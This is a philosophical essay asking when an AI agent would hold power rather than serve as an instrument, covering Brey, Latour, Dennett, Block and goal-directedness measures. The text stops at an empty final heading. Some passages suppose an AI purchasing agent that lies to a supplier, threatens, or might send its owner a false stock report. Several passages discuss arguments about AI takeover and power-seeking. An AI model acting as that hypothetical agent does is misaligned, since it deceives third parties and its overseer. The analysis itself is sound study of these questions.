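# When an AI would hold power rather than serve as an instrument: the minimal criteria of agency

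## Power holders, instruments and mediators

Power, as philosophers and social scientists usually understand it, is an agent's ability to bring things about, and especially to shape what other agents do. A power holder is an agent that has or exercises power. An instrument is a thing through which someone else's power works, as a police officer's power works through a baton. Some writers on AI risk argue that AI systems may come to hold power themselves, at humanity's expense. Others answer that AI is a tool, and that any power people see in it belongs to the companies, governments and individuals who use it. The two sides often agree about what the systems can do but disagree, usually without spelling it out, about what a thing must be to hold power.

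Philosophers have proposed several thresholds for agency. Daniel Dennett's is whether we can predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require that a system maintain itself as an individual and act according to its own norms. Christian List and Philip Pettit, writing about organizations, require representations, goals and a capacity to act on them. These are not theories of power, but they matter for power because its usual definitions use the word "agent" without explaining it.

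### Power-to and power-over

The word "power" covers two abilities, power-to and power-over. Power-to is the ability to bring about an outcome. In *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, the philosopher of technology Philip Brey (2007) gives the examples of someone who can floor an opponent and someone whose signature turns a bill into law. Power-over is control of a person, a thing or a process. Brey treats it as a special kind of power-to, since having power over someone amounts to being able to determine outcomes for that person. Parents, for example, have power over a child in that they can decide whether the child visits friends, gets sweets or watches television.

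Power over people can be power over their situation or over their behaviour. If A wants B out of a building, A can have guards carry B out, or A can threaten B until B walks out. The guards change B's location directly, while the threat changes it through B's own agency. Influence is weaker than either kind of power. It is the ability to make someone more likely to behave as one wants, without determining what they do. Brey treats the difference between influence and control as one of degree, which is relevant to software that slightly nudges a great many people.

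In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws much the same distinction between power-over and power-to. He holds that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do, even if the first never uses this ability. Having power over someone does not always wrong them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides the team's training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. He reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power-over. He defines power-to as the capacity to take a broad range of actions.

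Arguments about AI risk usually start from a broader definition of power. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith defined power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and Bales adopts this definition. It includes money and control of general-purpose technologies such as computing or energy generation. The risk argument relies on this breadth because, if some things are useful for almost any goal, systems with very different goals will have a reason to acquire them. This claim is called the instrumental convergence thesis.

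Bales points out that Carlsmith's definition describes power-to, the ability to do things, rather than power over others. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other party loses something, but a gain in power-to need not take anything from anyone. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and influential while patients gain abilities too. The inference from "AI systems will acquire power" to "people will lose it" therefore uses "power" in two senses, and anyone who draws it has to supply the steps in between.

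Carlsmith's definition also doesn't settle who holds power, because it only identifies resources. Money helps whoever controls the account, and nobody thinks the money itself is powerful. If an AI system can draw on an account, the account is a form of power under the definition, but whose power it is remains open. The risk argument fills that gap with a separate premise, which Bales states openly, that some AI systems will be goal-driven. This means that they select actions because those actions promote a goal. He also reports a referee's objection that nothing can be goal-driven unless it "gives a damn" (the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase), and that giving a damn requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks the objection should shift our views but doubts that it is decisive, partly because being goal-driven in a thinner sense may be enough to raise the worry about risk.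 Whether it is enough depends on what that thinner sense is.

### Power exercised through things

Brey's theory is the most useful one for this question because he wrote it to explain how artifacts enter into relations of power. These relations hold between agents, which may be individuals or groups. He calls the agent over whom power is exercised the power endurer. In his account of control over behaviour, adapted from the social theorist Brian Fay, A exercises power over B, roughly, when A deliberately gets B to do something B would not have done otherwise. A can do this by threatening a penalty, promising a scarce reward, removing B's alternatives, deceiving B or acting without B's knowledge, or using authority or persuasion.

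The word "deliberate" is disputed. Steven Lukes, who wrote a standard work on power, argues that the exercise of power need not be intentional, since people under someone's power may benefit that person in ways the person never explicitly had in mind. A servant might cook his landlord a good dinner to win favour, though the landlord never intended it. Brey answers that the landlord has not exercised power. In his view, an existing power relation has caused the servant to act, and power relations, unlike exercises of power, can exist without anyone's intention. He admits that this is "a mere matter of definition".

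The requirement of intention makes some difference for AI, though less than one might expect. People who choose titles for their videos to suit a website's ranking software resemble the servant, and a follower of Lukes could count their behaviour as an effect of power without asking whether the software intended anything. But Lukes's landlord is a person, and dropping the requirement of intention widens what counts as exercising power without removing the requirement that an agent exercise it. Brey also disagrees with Lukes about making a conflict of interests part of the definition, since a teacher can exercise power over a pupil for the pupil's own good. An AI system that did people nothing but good could therefore still hold power over them, if it could hold power at all.

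Brey distinguishes three ways of using an artifact to exercise power, according to where the power holder is. The power holder may be present, as when an officer restrains a suspect with a baton, or may act from a distance, as when someone shuts remote-controlled doors against a visitor. In the third way, delegation, the power holder sets up an artifact in advance and then takes no further part. According to Brey, A exercises power over B through a technological delegate T when A has configured T to do x, and A intends x to cause B to do y, which B would not have done without x. For example, a town council (A) exercises power over drivers (B) through a speed bump (T) when it installs the bump to give them a jolt (x) that makes them drive more slowly (y).

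Some delegates can produce the effect by themselves. A speed bump has what Brey calls intrinsic power to slow cars. Drivers brake beforehand to avoid the impact, and the impact slows those who don't. A speed camera only photographs cars. It slows traffic because drivers know that officials use the photographs to issue fines, so its power is derived from the officials. If they stopped issuing fines and drivers found out, the cameras would no longer slow traffic.

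Derived power can still belong to whoever exercises it, so having only derived power does not make something an instrument. Most human power beyond direct physical force depends on other people's cooperation. A judge's sentence, for example, takes effect because bailiffs and prison staff carry it out. An AI system whose payments work only because a bank honours them is, in that respect, in the same position as a finance minister.

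On Brey's account, an effect is not an exercise of power if nobody arranged it. People who walk too close to a fountain get wet, but nobody has exercised power over them, because nobody set the fountain up to penalize them. The theory therefore divides the effects of artifacts into those that some agent intended, which are exercises of that agent's power, and those that just happen, and this division works well for street furniture.

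### Five test cases

A theory of who holds power must sensibly classify very different kinds of things. The five cases below range from an obvious instrument to the kind of system that prompts the dispute, and they include a familiar holder of power.

A speed bump is a ridge in the road with no moving parts or sensors, and it slows ambulances and joyriders alike.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set value and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Unlike a speed bump, it can therefore respond to an open window, and it keeps correcting the temperature as long as it has electricity. If an employer locks an office thermostat at 18 degrees, the thermostat also controls the temperature in which other people spend their day.

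A recommender system is software that decides which videos, posts or products a website shows to each visitor. In a typical design, it gathers candidate items, uses records of past behaviour to estimate how likely the visitor is to click, watch or buy, and puts the highest-scoring items on top. The visitor's response becomes data for the next round. The company running the site chooses which quantity the system maximizes, but nobody there chooses what a particular visitor sees, and the company may not expect some of the effects on what people read and believe.

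A company owns property, signs contracts, hires and dismisses people, and can outlive its founders. People designed it, by statute and charter, to serve purposes. People ordinarily speak of organizations as holding power, and Brey's theory also counts them as power holders.

The last case is a language-model agent with tools, memory and a budget. At its core is a language model, a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. On its own the model takes in text, puts out text and stops. To turn it into an agent, engineers write a surrounding program, which they call a scaffold or harness, and the program runs the model in a loop:

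1. The program gives the model a standing set of instructions, the task, and a description of the tools available, such as web search, email, a computer's command line or a payment service.
2. The model produces text. If the text has the form of a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool.
3. The program adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened record.
4. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

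A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and usually retains nothing between runs, so the program also provides memory, in the form of files or a database where the model can write notes and read them later. The budget consists of a limit on computation, such as a maximum number of steps, and money in an account the agent can spend from.

Suppose a small shop uses such an agent to keep its shelves stocked. The agent can read sales records, write to suppliers and spend up to a fixed sum each month, and it keeps notes on which suppliers deliver late. The owner checks in once a week.

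Brey's formula applies easily to some of what this agent does. If the owner tells it to warn late suppliers that the shop will go elsewhere, and a supplier speeds up deliveries, then the owner has exercised power over the supplier through a technological delegate. Suppose instead that the owner says only "keep the shelves full", and the agent comes up with the warning itself. The owner did not configure the agent to issue threats, or even think of them. One can stretch the formula to cover this case by describing x more vaguely, as "whatever keeps the shelves full". The stretch is not absurd, because something similar happens with human delegates. Brey follows the French sociologist and philosopher Bruno Latour in noting that people, too, can act on someone else's behalf on instructions given in advance.

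A human buyer who works for the shop and sends the same warning is the owner's delegate, but she also exercises power of her own over the supplier. People often hold both roles at once, as police officers do. So the fact that an AI system works on someone's behalf does not show that it is only an instrument. Showing that would require a further argument that the system lacks something the buyer has.

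In a harder case, the agent falsely tells a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price, and the supplier cuts its own. The owner would have forbidden this. By Brey's formula, the owner has not exercised power over the supplier, because the owner neither set the agent up to lie nor intended the lie's effect. Then either the supplier's loss is an accident, or the agent has manipulated the supplier and is the power holder. "Accident" seems a poor word when the message's content fits its effect so closely. But "manipulation" implies that the agent was after something, and Brey, who was writing about artifacts that could not raise the question, does not explain when that is true of a machine.

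### The claim that no artifact holds power

One response is the neutrality thesis, which denies that the question can arise. It holds that technologies only make it quicker or easier to reach ends that people choose, and that any values or power we find in them belong to the people who make and use them. The philosopher Joseph Pitt is one of its main defenders. In its favor, the thesis fits the way most people talk about hammers and speed bumps. It also blocks a convenient excuse, since a firm that says "the algorithm decided" is often hiding a decision of its own.

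Of the two claims that go by this name, only one is in serious trouble, the claim that artifacts add nothing to what their users want. Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, reports general agreement in technology studies that this is false, and that new technologies often change society in ways unrelated to their intended functions. A famous example is the bridges over the roads to Long Island, near New York. Langdon Winner claimed that many were no more than about nine feet high, too low for buses, and so kept out the many Black New Yorkers who depended on public transport. Brey attributes this effect to the combination of the bridges and their setting. Nine-foot bridges would exclude nobody in a place where buses are lower or everyone has a car. He notes that when the setting later changed, the same bridges came to shut out owners of camper vans, whom no planner of the time had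 in mind.

The side effects that Winner and Brey describe are compatible with the claim that artifacts hold no power. A bridge can have consequences that its builders never wanted and still hold no power over camper vans. Brey's later theory leaves us with the view that power holders are always people or groups of people. In that theory, artifacts exert power on behalf of others, and the holders are agents.

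Social constructivists in technology studies support the same restriction on different grounds. As Brey's earlier essay describes them, they trace an artifact's apparent agency to how people interpret and use it. In their view, even the authoritarian security around nuclear weapons comes from people seeing the bomb as lethal and easily stolen, not directly from its physics. Applied to AI, the argument would be that a system has only as much power as people give it by deferring to it. That may be true, but it wouldn't show that the power isn't the system's, since a king's power also depends on people treating him as king and is still his.

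The neutrality thesis has a more basic fault as an answer about AI, because it classifies a system as an instrument before anyone has examined it. If artifacts are defined as things that serve other people's ends, then the shop's agent is an instrument, and it would remain one even if it ran for fifty years after the owner's death, earned its own money and hired its own staff. No behaviour could count against this classification, because it rests on a decision about how to use a word.

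Companies show why the decision needs defending. People make companies deliberately and for a purpose, as they make tools. If being made to serve others were enough to disqualify a thing from holding power, companies would hold none, which hardly anyone believes. One could reply that a company consists of people and a computer program does not. That may be right, but it replaces a claim about being a means with a claim about composition, and anyone who makes it has to explain why composition matters. A more cautious defender could say only that no artifact so far has met the criteria for holding power. This position is respectable, but it requires an account of those criteria, which the neutrality thesis was supposed to make unnecessary.

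### The claim that whatever makes a difference acts

Actor-network theory goes to the opposite extreme and counts as an actor anything that makes a difference to what happens. Its founders, among them Latour and Michel Callon, refused to assume that people act and things do not. In their view, an explanation of social life has to follow the whole chain of actors, human and nonhuman.

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour begins with a door at an institute in Paris that people leave open, letting in the cold. The institute could train every visitor, pay a porter, or fit an automatic door-closer. Fitting the closer gives a mechanism a task that a person would otherwise have to do, which Latour calls delegation. To find out what any nonhuman thing does, he suggests imagining what people or other things would have to do if it were absent. By that test, a door-closer does a porter's work.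 Mechanisms also impose behaviour on the people who use them, which he calls prescription. A closer with a strong spring requires visitors to be quick, and one with a hydraulic piston needs a good push, so Latour's small nephews and his grandmother cannot get in without help. He observes that the French name for a speed bump, *gendarme couché*, means a policeman lying down, and concludes that he can see "only actors", some human and some nonhuman, who exchange their properties.

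The door excludes the grandmother, but nobody meant it to, so by Brey's formula no one has exercised power over her by means of it. Latour's method still captures the effect, and its great advantage is that it misses very little. In the abstract of his essay *Technology is Society Made Durable* (1991), Latour sets out a larger aim, to explain power itself. He argues that social theorists have struggled with the subject partly because they overlooked the artifacts that make social forces last.

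Latour's best-known illustration is a hotel key. In Keymolen's retelling, guests in Paris were distracted by the city and often forgot to hand in their keys at the desk, so hotel owners had to ask whether it was foolish to keep relying on them. The owners' remedy was to attach a heavy weight to each key. Brey classes the weighted key as delegated pressure, because the weight makes the key a nuisance to carry around. Latour is interested in how the owner's wish changes on its way to the guest. The owner would like guests to be considerate and remember their keys, but guests now hand them in to get rid of the weight. The owner gets the keys back even though the guests are no more considerate than before.

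Latour distinguishes intermediaries from mediators in *Reassembling the Social*, as quoted on the blog New Savanna (2015). An intermediary passes meaning or force along unchanged, so that "defining its inputs is enough to define its outputs", while a mediator transforms and distorts what it carries. The weight is a mediator because it turns a request into a physical inconvenience. A cable that carries a phone call would normally count as an intermediary.

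The shop's agent is a mediator to a high degree. Given the instruction "Keep the shelves full", it may produce a polite order, a threat or a lie, and which one is hard to predict from the instruction. The term "mediator" describes what happens to an instruction as it is passed on, not a position halfway between instrument and power holder. A thing can alter instructions drastically without having any power of its own. The weighted key is a mediator and also wholly the hotel's instrument. A secretary who rewrites her employer's letters is a mediator, a delegate and an agent.

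Recent work applies the approach to language models. The article *the material agency of a large language model* (2025) places these systems in a network that includes human workers, technology companies, and environmental and technological agents, and shifts attention away from the individual user. Greta Timaite and Castelle dispute an assumption they find throughout decades of AI research, that agency is purely a property of an individual. They are responding to companies' claims that neural-network agents can act more and more autonomously. Their warning is fair, because talk of "the agent" makes it easy to forget the owner, the payment service and the company that trained the model, and the shop's agent needs all of them to order a box of soap.

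Actor-network theory misses little because it counts everything that makes a difference as an actor, but for the same reason it fails as a theory of who holds power. Every item on the list of test cases acts, and the theory offers no further distinction that would make the company a power holder but not the speed bump. Latour would probably not mind. He says that the division between humans and nonhumans interests him less than the complete chain along which actions are distributed, and he may be right when the aim is to describe how traffic slows down or how doors stay shut. But people who ask whether an AI system could take power want to know whether something new would then be in the chain, and the theory has no terms for the difference they have in mind. Drivers who resent a speed bump can dig it up, or they can write to the council, which, unlike the speed bump, could change its mind.

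The phrase "power-seeking" has the same problem. Latour admires the hydraulic door-closer for drawing energy from each person who passes, storing it and using it to shut the door. In a loose sense the device gathers what it needs, and an actor-network theorist could describe it as enlisting the passers-by. In the risk argument that Bales examines, a system seeks power only if it selects an action *because* the action promotes its goal, and it would presumably select another if circumstances changed. The door-closer has only one way to get its energy, which engineers gave it. If we call both the door-closer and such a system power-seeking, the instrumental convergence thesis loses its purpose, which was to predict what systems with goals would do.

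The verdicts on the five cases look like this:

| Case | Neutrality thesis | Brey's theory | Actor-network theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | Instrument | Delegate of the council, with intrinsic power | Actor |
| Thermostat | Instrument | Delegate, where someone sets it to control other people's conditions | Actor |
| Recommender system | Instrument | Delegate for effects the company intends; other effects are no one's exercise of power | Actor |
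| Company | Holder, if "artifact" excludes things that consist of people | Holder | Actor |
| Language-model agent | Instrument, whatever it does | Delegate for effects someone intends; otherwise undecided | Actor |

Brey's column is the only one in which the entry for the language-model agent depends on what happened, and the only one with a gap. To fill the gap, we need a condition that a company meets and a speed bump does not. The condition must not mention biology or include everything that has an effect. The thermostat shows why this is difficult, because it registers the room's temperature, has a target, and acts to reduce the difference between them, which is close to how many people would define wanting something.

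## Dennett's intentional stance: agency as what predicts behaviour

Daniel Dennett held that even a thermostat has beliefs and desires, though very meagre ones, and that the useful question is how it differs from richer cases. He came to this view by asking how people predict behaviour rather than what minds are made of. He introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), using the example of a chess-playing computer. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he extended it to clams, apple trees and stockbrokers, and drew from it a general claim about what it takes to have a belief.

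### Three ways to predict

To predict something from the physical stance, one works out what it consists of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's setting when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method also works for hearts and kidneys, which evolution designed. It fails when the thing breaks or the conditions are strange, so predicting what a clock pumped full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

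The intentional stance ignores the design as well. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out what it ought to want. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and goes on to whatever they think will get them these things.
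4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

A chess computer shows why the intentional stance is useful. Tracing the current through its circuits is a hopeless way to predict its next move, and reading its program is a slow one. A decent player can instead ask what a good move would be, which rarely identifies a single move but cuts a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

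The shop owner from the earlier example predicts her purchasing agent's behaviour in the same way. If the usual soap supplier runs out, she expects the agent to look for another supplier within the budget. She doesn't know the numbers inside the language model, and knowing them would not help her.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett claims that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be reliably and abundantly predicted from the intentional stance, and that nothing more is needed. He calls such a system an intentional system. "Intentional" here refers less to intentions than to intentionality, which Dennett and Haugeland define in *Intentionality* (1987) as aboutness. A belief, for example, can be about icebergs.

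Dennett excludes objects when crediting them with beliefs and desires adds nothing to our predictions. Without this limit, his criterion would seem to count everything as an agent. For example, a lecturer could credit his lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and the desire to stay there, and he would correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that it would stay put, and the lecturer made up the belief and desire to fit. The speed bump fails for the same reason, since its shape and material already account for all that it does to a car.

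But whether the intentional stance adds anything seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behaviour without it, and Robert Nozick suggested that vastly more intelligent Martians might predict ours without it, by calculating the path of every particle in our bodies. Dennett answers that these Martians would still be missing something. He imagines a human and a Martian overhearing Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call, which makes it clear that someone is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner, and should buy a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating every swerve and stop along the route, and cannot understand how the human did it. The trip could have gone in countless ways that ended with the same car in the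 same drive, and a Martian who sees only particles does not see what these have in common. So people are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is a matter of fact.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the point more exact using information theory. A picture of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If each row repeats ten black dots and ten white ones, with a few strays, sending the rule and a list of the strays takes far fewer. On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. As the strays multiply, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no longer shorter and there is no pattern.

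Dennett's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid's future perfectly. Certain arrangements of cells travel across the grid or destroy one another, and in principle one can build a computer out of them and program it to play chess. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take around 10 trillion cells. Someone who knew only the rule would have to work out the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks to learn the next move, while someone who recognized a chess player could make a good guess in her head. The example is a good reply to the argument that a language model cannot be after anything because it only does arithmetic,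 since the grid does even less than arithmetic and treating part of it as trying to win is still much the best way to predict it.

Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that, under this definition, one person's behaviour can contain two real patterns with no deeper fact about which of them gives the person's actual beliefs. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a theory of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over the years, and each man treats his failed predictions as noise. But Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett holds that even her suicide would not necessarily prove Brown's theory the better one, since Jones may have been right on other occasions where Brown was wrong.

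This matters a lot for AI. One observer may think the shop's agent is trying to keep the shelves full, and another may think it is trying to win the owner's approval. Their predictions could agree for months and differ only when the agent has a chance to send the owner a false stock report. Arguments about AI risk are largely about rare occasions like this. A theory that allows two interpretations to be equally good overall, even though they differ on those occasions, is less reassuring than its success in ordinary use suggests.

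### The thermostat, poor and enriched

Dennett first credits the thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then withdraws most of them. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment, so it can hardly have a concept of heat. At most it "believes" that something is too much one way or too much the other, and its states concern this particular boiler only because someone connected it to this boiler.

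He then imagines improving the device by adding an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, until only one interpretation of its internal states is workable in practice. If someone moves such a device to new surroundings, its state changes to suit them. Dennett thinks this close fit between a system's organization and its surroundings is what people mean when they say that the system represents the world. He finds "no magic moment" between the thermostat and us, only differences of degree, but these are so great that understanding a thermostat helps very little in understanding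 a person.

The shop's agent is not far from a heating system that shops around for fuel, which was a fantasy in 1981, but it fits Dennett's richer case unevenly. Its picture of the world is detailed and hard to transfer to another setting, because the agent would respond to the difference if it received hospital records instead of soap orders. However, its owner can replace the goal "keep the shelves full" with "book my holiday" by typing one sentence, which is about as easy as attaching a thermostat to a water tank. In his account of enrichment, Dennett mostly explains what makes beliefs specific, and he says less about what makes a goal belong firmly to the system that pursues it.

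Jonathan Bennett, who is otherwise sympathetic to Dennett, offers a sharper line than "more or less rich". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. They have in common that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Bennett calls this the unity condition. A thermostat seems to fail it, because one mechanism, such as a strip of metal that bends as it warms, explains every occasion when we might say it "wants" the room warmer. The shop's agent writes letters, searches the web, compares prices and makes payments, and the simplest thing these have in common is that they tend to fill shelves.

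### A machine that only looks up its answers

If prediction is all that counts, how a system produces its behaviour should not matter, so long as the behaviour is right. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a counterexample to this kind of view, a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer, and stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

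The machine gives a sensible answer to whatever the person types. Block says that it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence by conversational ability, not against Dennett's account of belief. But Dennett's account faces the same objection, because we would predict the machine by treating it as Aunt Bertha, and by Dennett's criterion it would therefore have her opinions.

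One reply is that no such machine could exist. Block himself reports that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's talk takes a hundred of them, the list has 10<sup>1500</sup> entries, more than there are particles in the universe. Dennett also argues from this kind of rapid growth. A small increase in what a system must handle tends to multiply the complexity it needs, so a brain, which is finite and quick, must represent things in some compact and general way. On this view, successful behaviour across a wide range of situations is excellent evidence that a system is not using a lookup table.

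Block replies that it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine, because a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. And if his opponents amend the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only when it avoids an explosive search, they have put a condition on its inner workings, which is what he was arguing for. He seems to be right. But conceding this makes little difference to anyone asking about machines that exist, who can still use behaviour as evidence and exclude systems that merely retrieve stored answers.

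Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. He compares the machine to a man who woos a woman with poetry a friend whispers to him. The comparison is apt but probably doesn't help his case, because the woman can't tell from the words alone that a friend is supplying them.

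Block's machine is more useful for thinking about power than about intelligence. He says that if it makes a good pun, the programmers can name the colleague who thought of it. But he thinks a designed machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would show intelligence of its own, just as children do even if their parents worked hard on them. If Block's machine prints a threat, some programmer composed it as a reply to the exact words the machine received. The machine therefore fits Brey's formula for a technological delegate perfectly, and any power over the reader is the programmer's. By contrast, nobody had composed the warning when the shop's agent told a late supplier that the shop would go elsewhere.

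### Goals that come from the makers

Still, somebody gave the agent its goal. The owner wanted full shelves, and the company that trained the model wanted it to do as users ask. Philosophers raise a general form of this objection when they distinguish original from derived intentionality. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things only because people write and read it, and it is still a tool when it is put in a computer that answers questions. A chess program has the goal of winning only because a programmer wanted it to have that goal. John Searle and Jerry Fodor held that the states of artifacts like these have only derived intentionality, while human thoughts have the original kind. If an AI system's goals derive from its makers, its power would seem to derive from them too.

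Dennett answered with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to have yourself frozen until 2401. Your capsule will need energy and protection for some four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone decided to build a freeway through it. So you build a large robot that can move, and put the capsule inside.

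You will be unconscious and unable to steer, so the robot has to find energy, detect danger early and make plans that you never thought of. Other people may have had the same idea, in which case their robots will compete with yours for fuel and water, and yours will need to judge when an alliance is worth the risk. A robot that can do all this will form subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century to carry out. Another robot might also persuade yours to stop protecting you and serve some other mission.

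Anyone who thinks that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because its whole purpose comes from you. Dennett replies that in that case neither do we. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of living things as survival machines, which natural selection has shaped to carry genes into the future. We can ignore the interests of our genes, and often do, much as the robot can abandon its passenger. If being designed for the benefit of something else makes a system's goals derived, then ours are derived. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* calls this strategy surprising, since Dennett grants that the intentionality of computers is derived and then argues that ours is too.

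That work goes on to attack a weak point in the comparison by asking whether biology supports the claim that our intentionality is derived because evolution designed us. The robot's owner had a purpose, but natural selection has none, as Dennett says himself, and genes cannot represent anything. A critic can therefore define a derived goal as one that some mind has assigned, and point out that no mind assigned our goals to us.

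That definition saves the distinction but makes it much less useful. Two robots could be alike in every part even though an engineer designed one and the other came out of a long process of blind variation and selection. They would search for fuel in the same places, make the same bargains and abandon their passengers under the same conditions. The critic has to say that one of them has goals of its own and the other has none. That may be right about what their internal states mean, but it would make no difference to a third robot competing with them for fuel, because both would behave the same way.

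Fred Dretske, another of Dennett's opponents, thought that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning from its environment. Dennett objected that there is no principled point at which the learning stops and the meaning is fixed. Dretske's condition would not obviously exclude a language model, which gets nearly all its abilities from training.

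Dennett's argument shows that a goal's having come from someone else is not enough to disqualify it as the robot's own, as the case of companies already suggested. It does not prove that artifacts can have goals of their own in whatever sense people do. Whoever supplies a goal can usually also correct it, but in this story the owner supplies the robot's goal and, once frozen, has no way to correct it.

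### Measuring whether something has a goal

Several groups of AI researchers have tried to turn the intentional stance into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg describe a system either as a device, by stating directly which output follows which input, or as an agent, by stating a function that it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent from how well each kind of description predicts its behaviour. They illustrate the method on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

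An example with invented numbers shows how this kind of reasoning goes. Suppose someone puts ten different obstacles in the way of the shop's agent: a supplier closes, a payment bounces, a web page changes its layout. Each time the shelves end up full. Suppose also that a system really directed at full shelves would overcome any one obstacle with probability 0.9, and that a system following a fixed routine would happen to get past it with probability 0.5. An observer who began as a sceptic, giving odds of 1 to 100 that the agent is goal-directed, should now calculate:

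$$\frac{1}{100}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{10}\approx\frac{1}{100}\times 357\approx 3.6$$

The odds are now about 3.6 to 1 in favour, or 78 percent. A single failure among the ten would have left them at about 0.4 to 1, or 28 percent. The result also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the fixed routine already contained the right response to each of these ten obstacles, it would predict the successes just as well, and the trials would not have changed the odds. Such a routine would be a small version of Block's machine, and the remedy is to use obstacles that no one could have prepared for.

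In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Suppose someone rewires a building so that the thermostat's "on" signal starts the air conditioning. An ordinary thermostat will keep sending the signal as the room gets colder, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But an engineer who heard about the rewiring would change the thermostat, so a system that includes the engineer does adapt.

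This definition is more relevant to the question of power than the others because it focuses on where the adapting happens. If stern letters began to drive suppliers away, the shop's agent might detect this in its records and change its tone, or it might keep sending them until the owner rewrote its instructions. In the second case, the owner and her software together form the goal-directed system.

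In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a quantity, maximum entropy goal-directedness. One starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function *U* that gives every outcome a score. Then one considers choosers that favour high scores to some degree and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision among *n* options, such a chooser picks option *a* with a probability *p<sub>β</sub>(a)* proportional to *e<sup>βU(a)</sup>*, where *β* is the strength of the preference. In this simple case the measure is

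$$\mathrm{MEG}_U=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\beta(a)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

with the average taken over what the system actually does. In words, it is how much better one can predict the system by assuming that it pursues *U* than by guessing at random. A system that always takes the best of four options scores 2 bits, and one that chooses blindly scores 0. A thermostat that is always right about "on" and "off" can score no more than 1 bit per decision, which puts a number on Dennett's remark that it is a very poor case. The measure inherits the trouble over Ella, however, since a system can score well on two different goals that happen to have favoured the same choices so far.

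Whether to count the engineer as part of the thermostat is one case of a general problem. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference, which includes choices such as where the system ends and its environment begins. They argue that each of the properties others have proposed as essential to agency, such as being an individual and having goals, depends on the frame.

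Agency, like speed, can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of taste. Once someone specifies the system and the candidate goal, the calculations above have definite answers. Dennett similarly held that people choose whether to adopt the stance but not whether it succeeds. But disputes about power are often about which frame to choose. In the shop example, we find a system that pursues full shelves whether we draw the boundary around the shop's agent or around the whole shop.

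### Whose power it is

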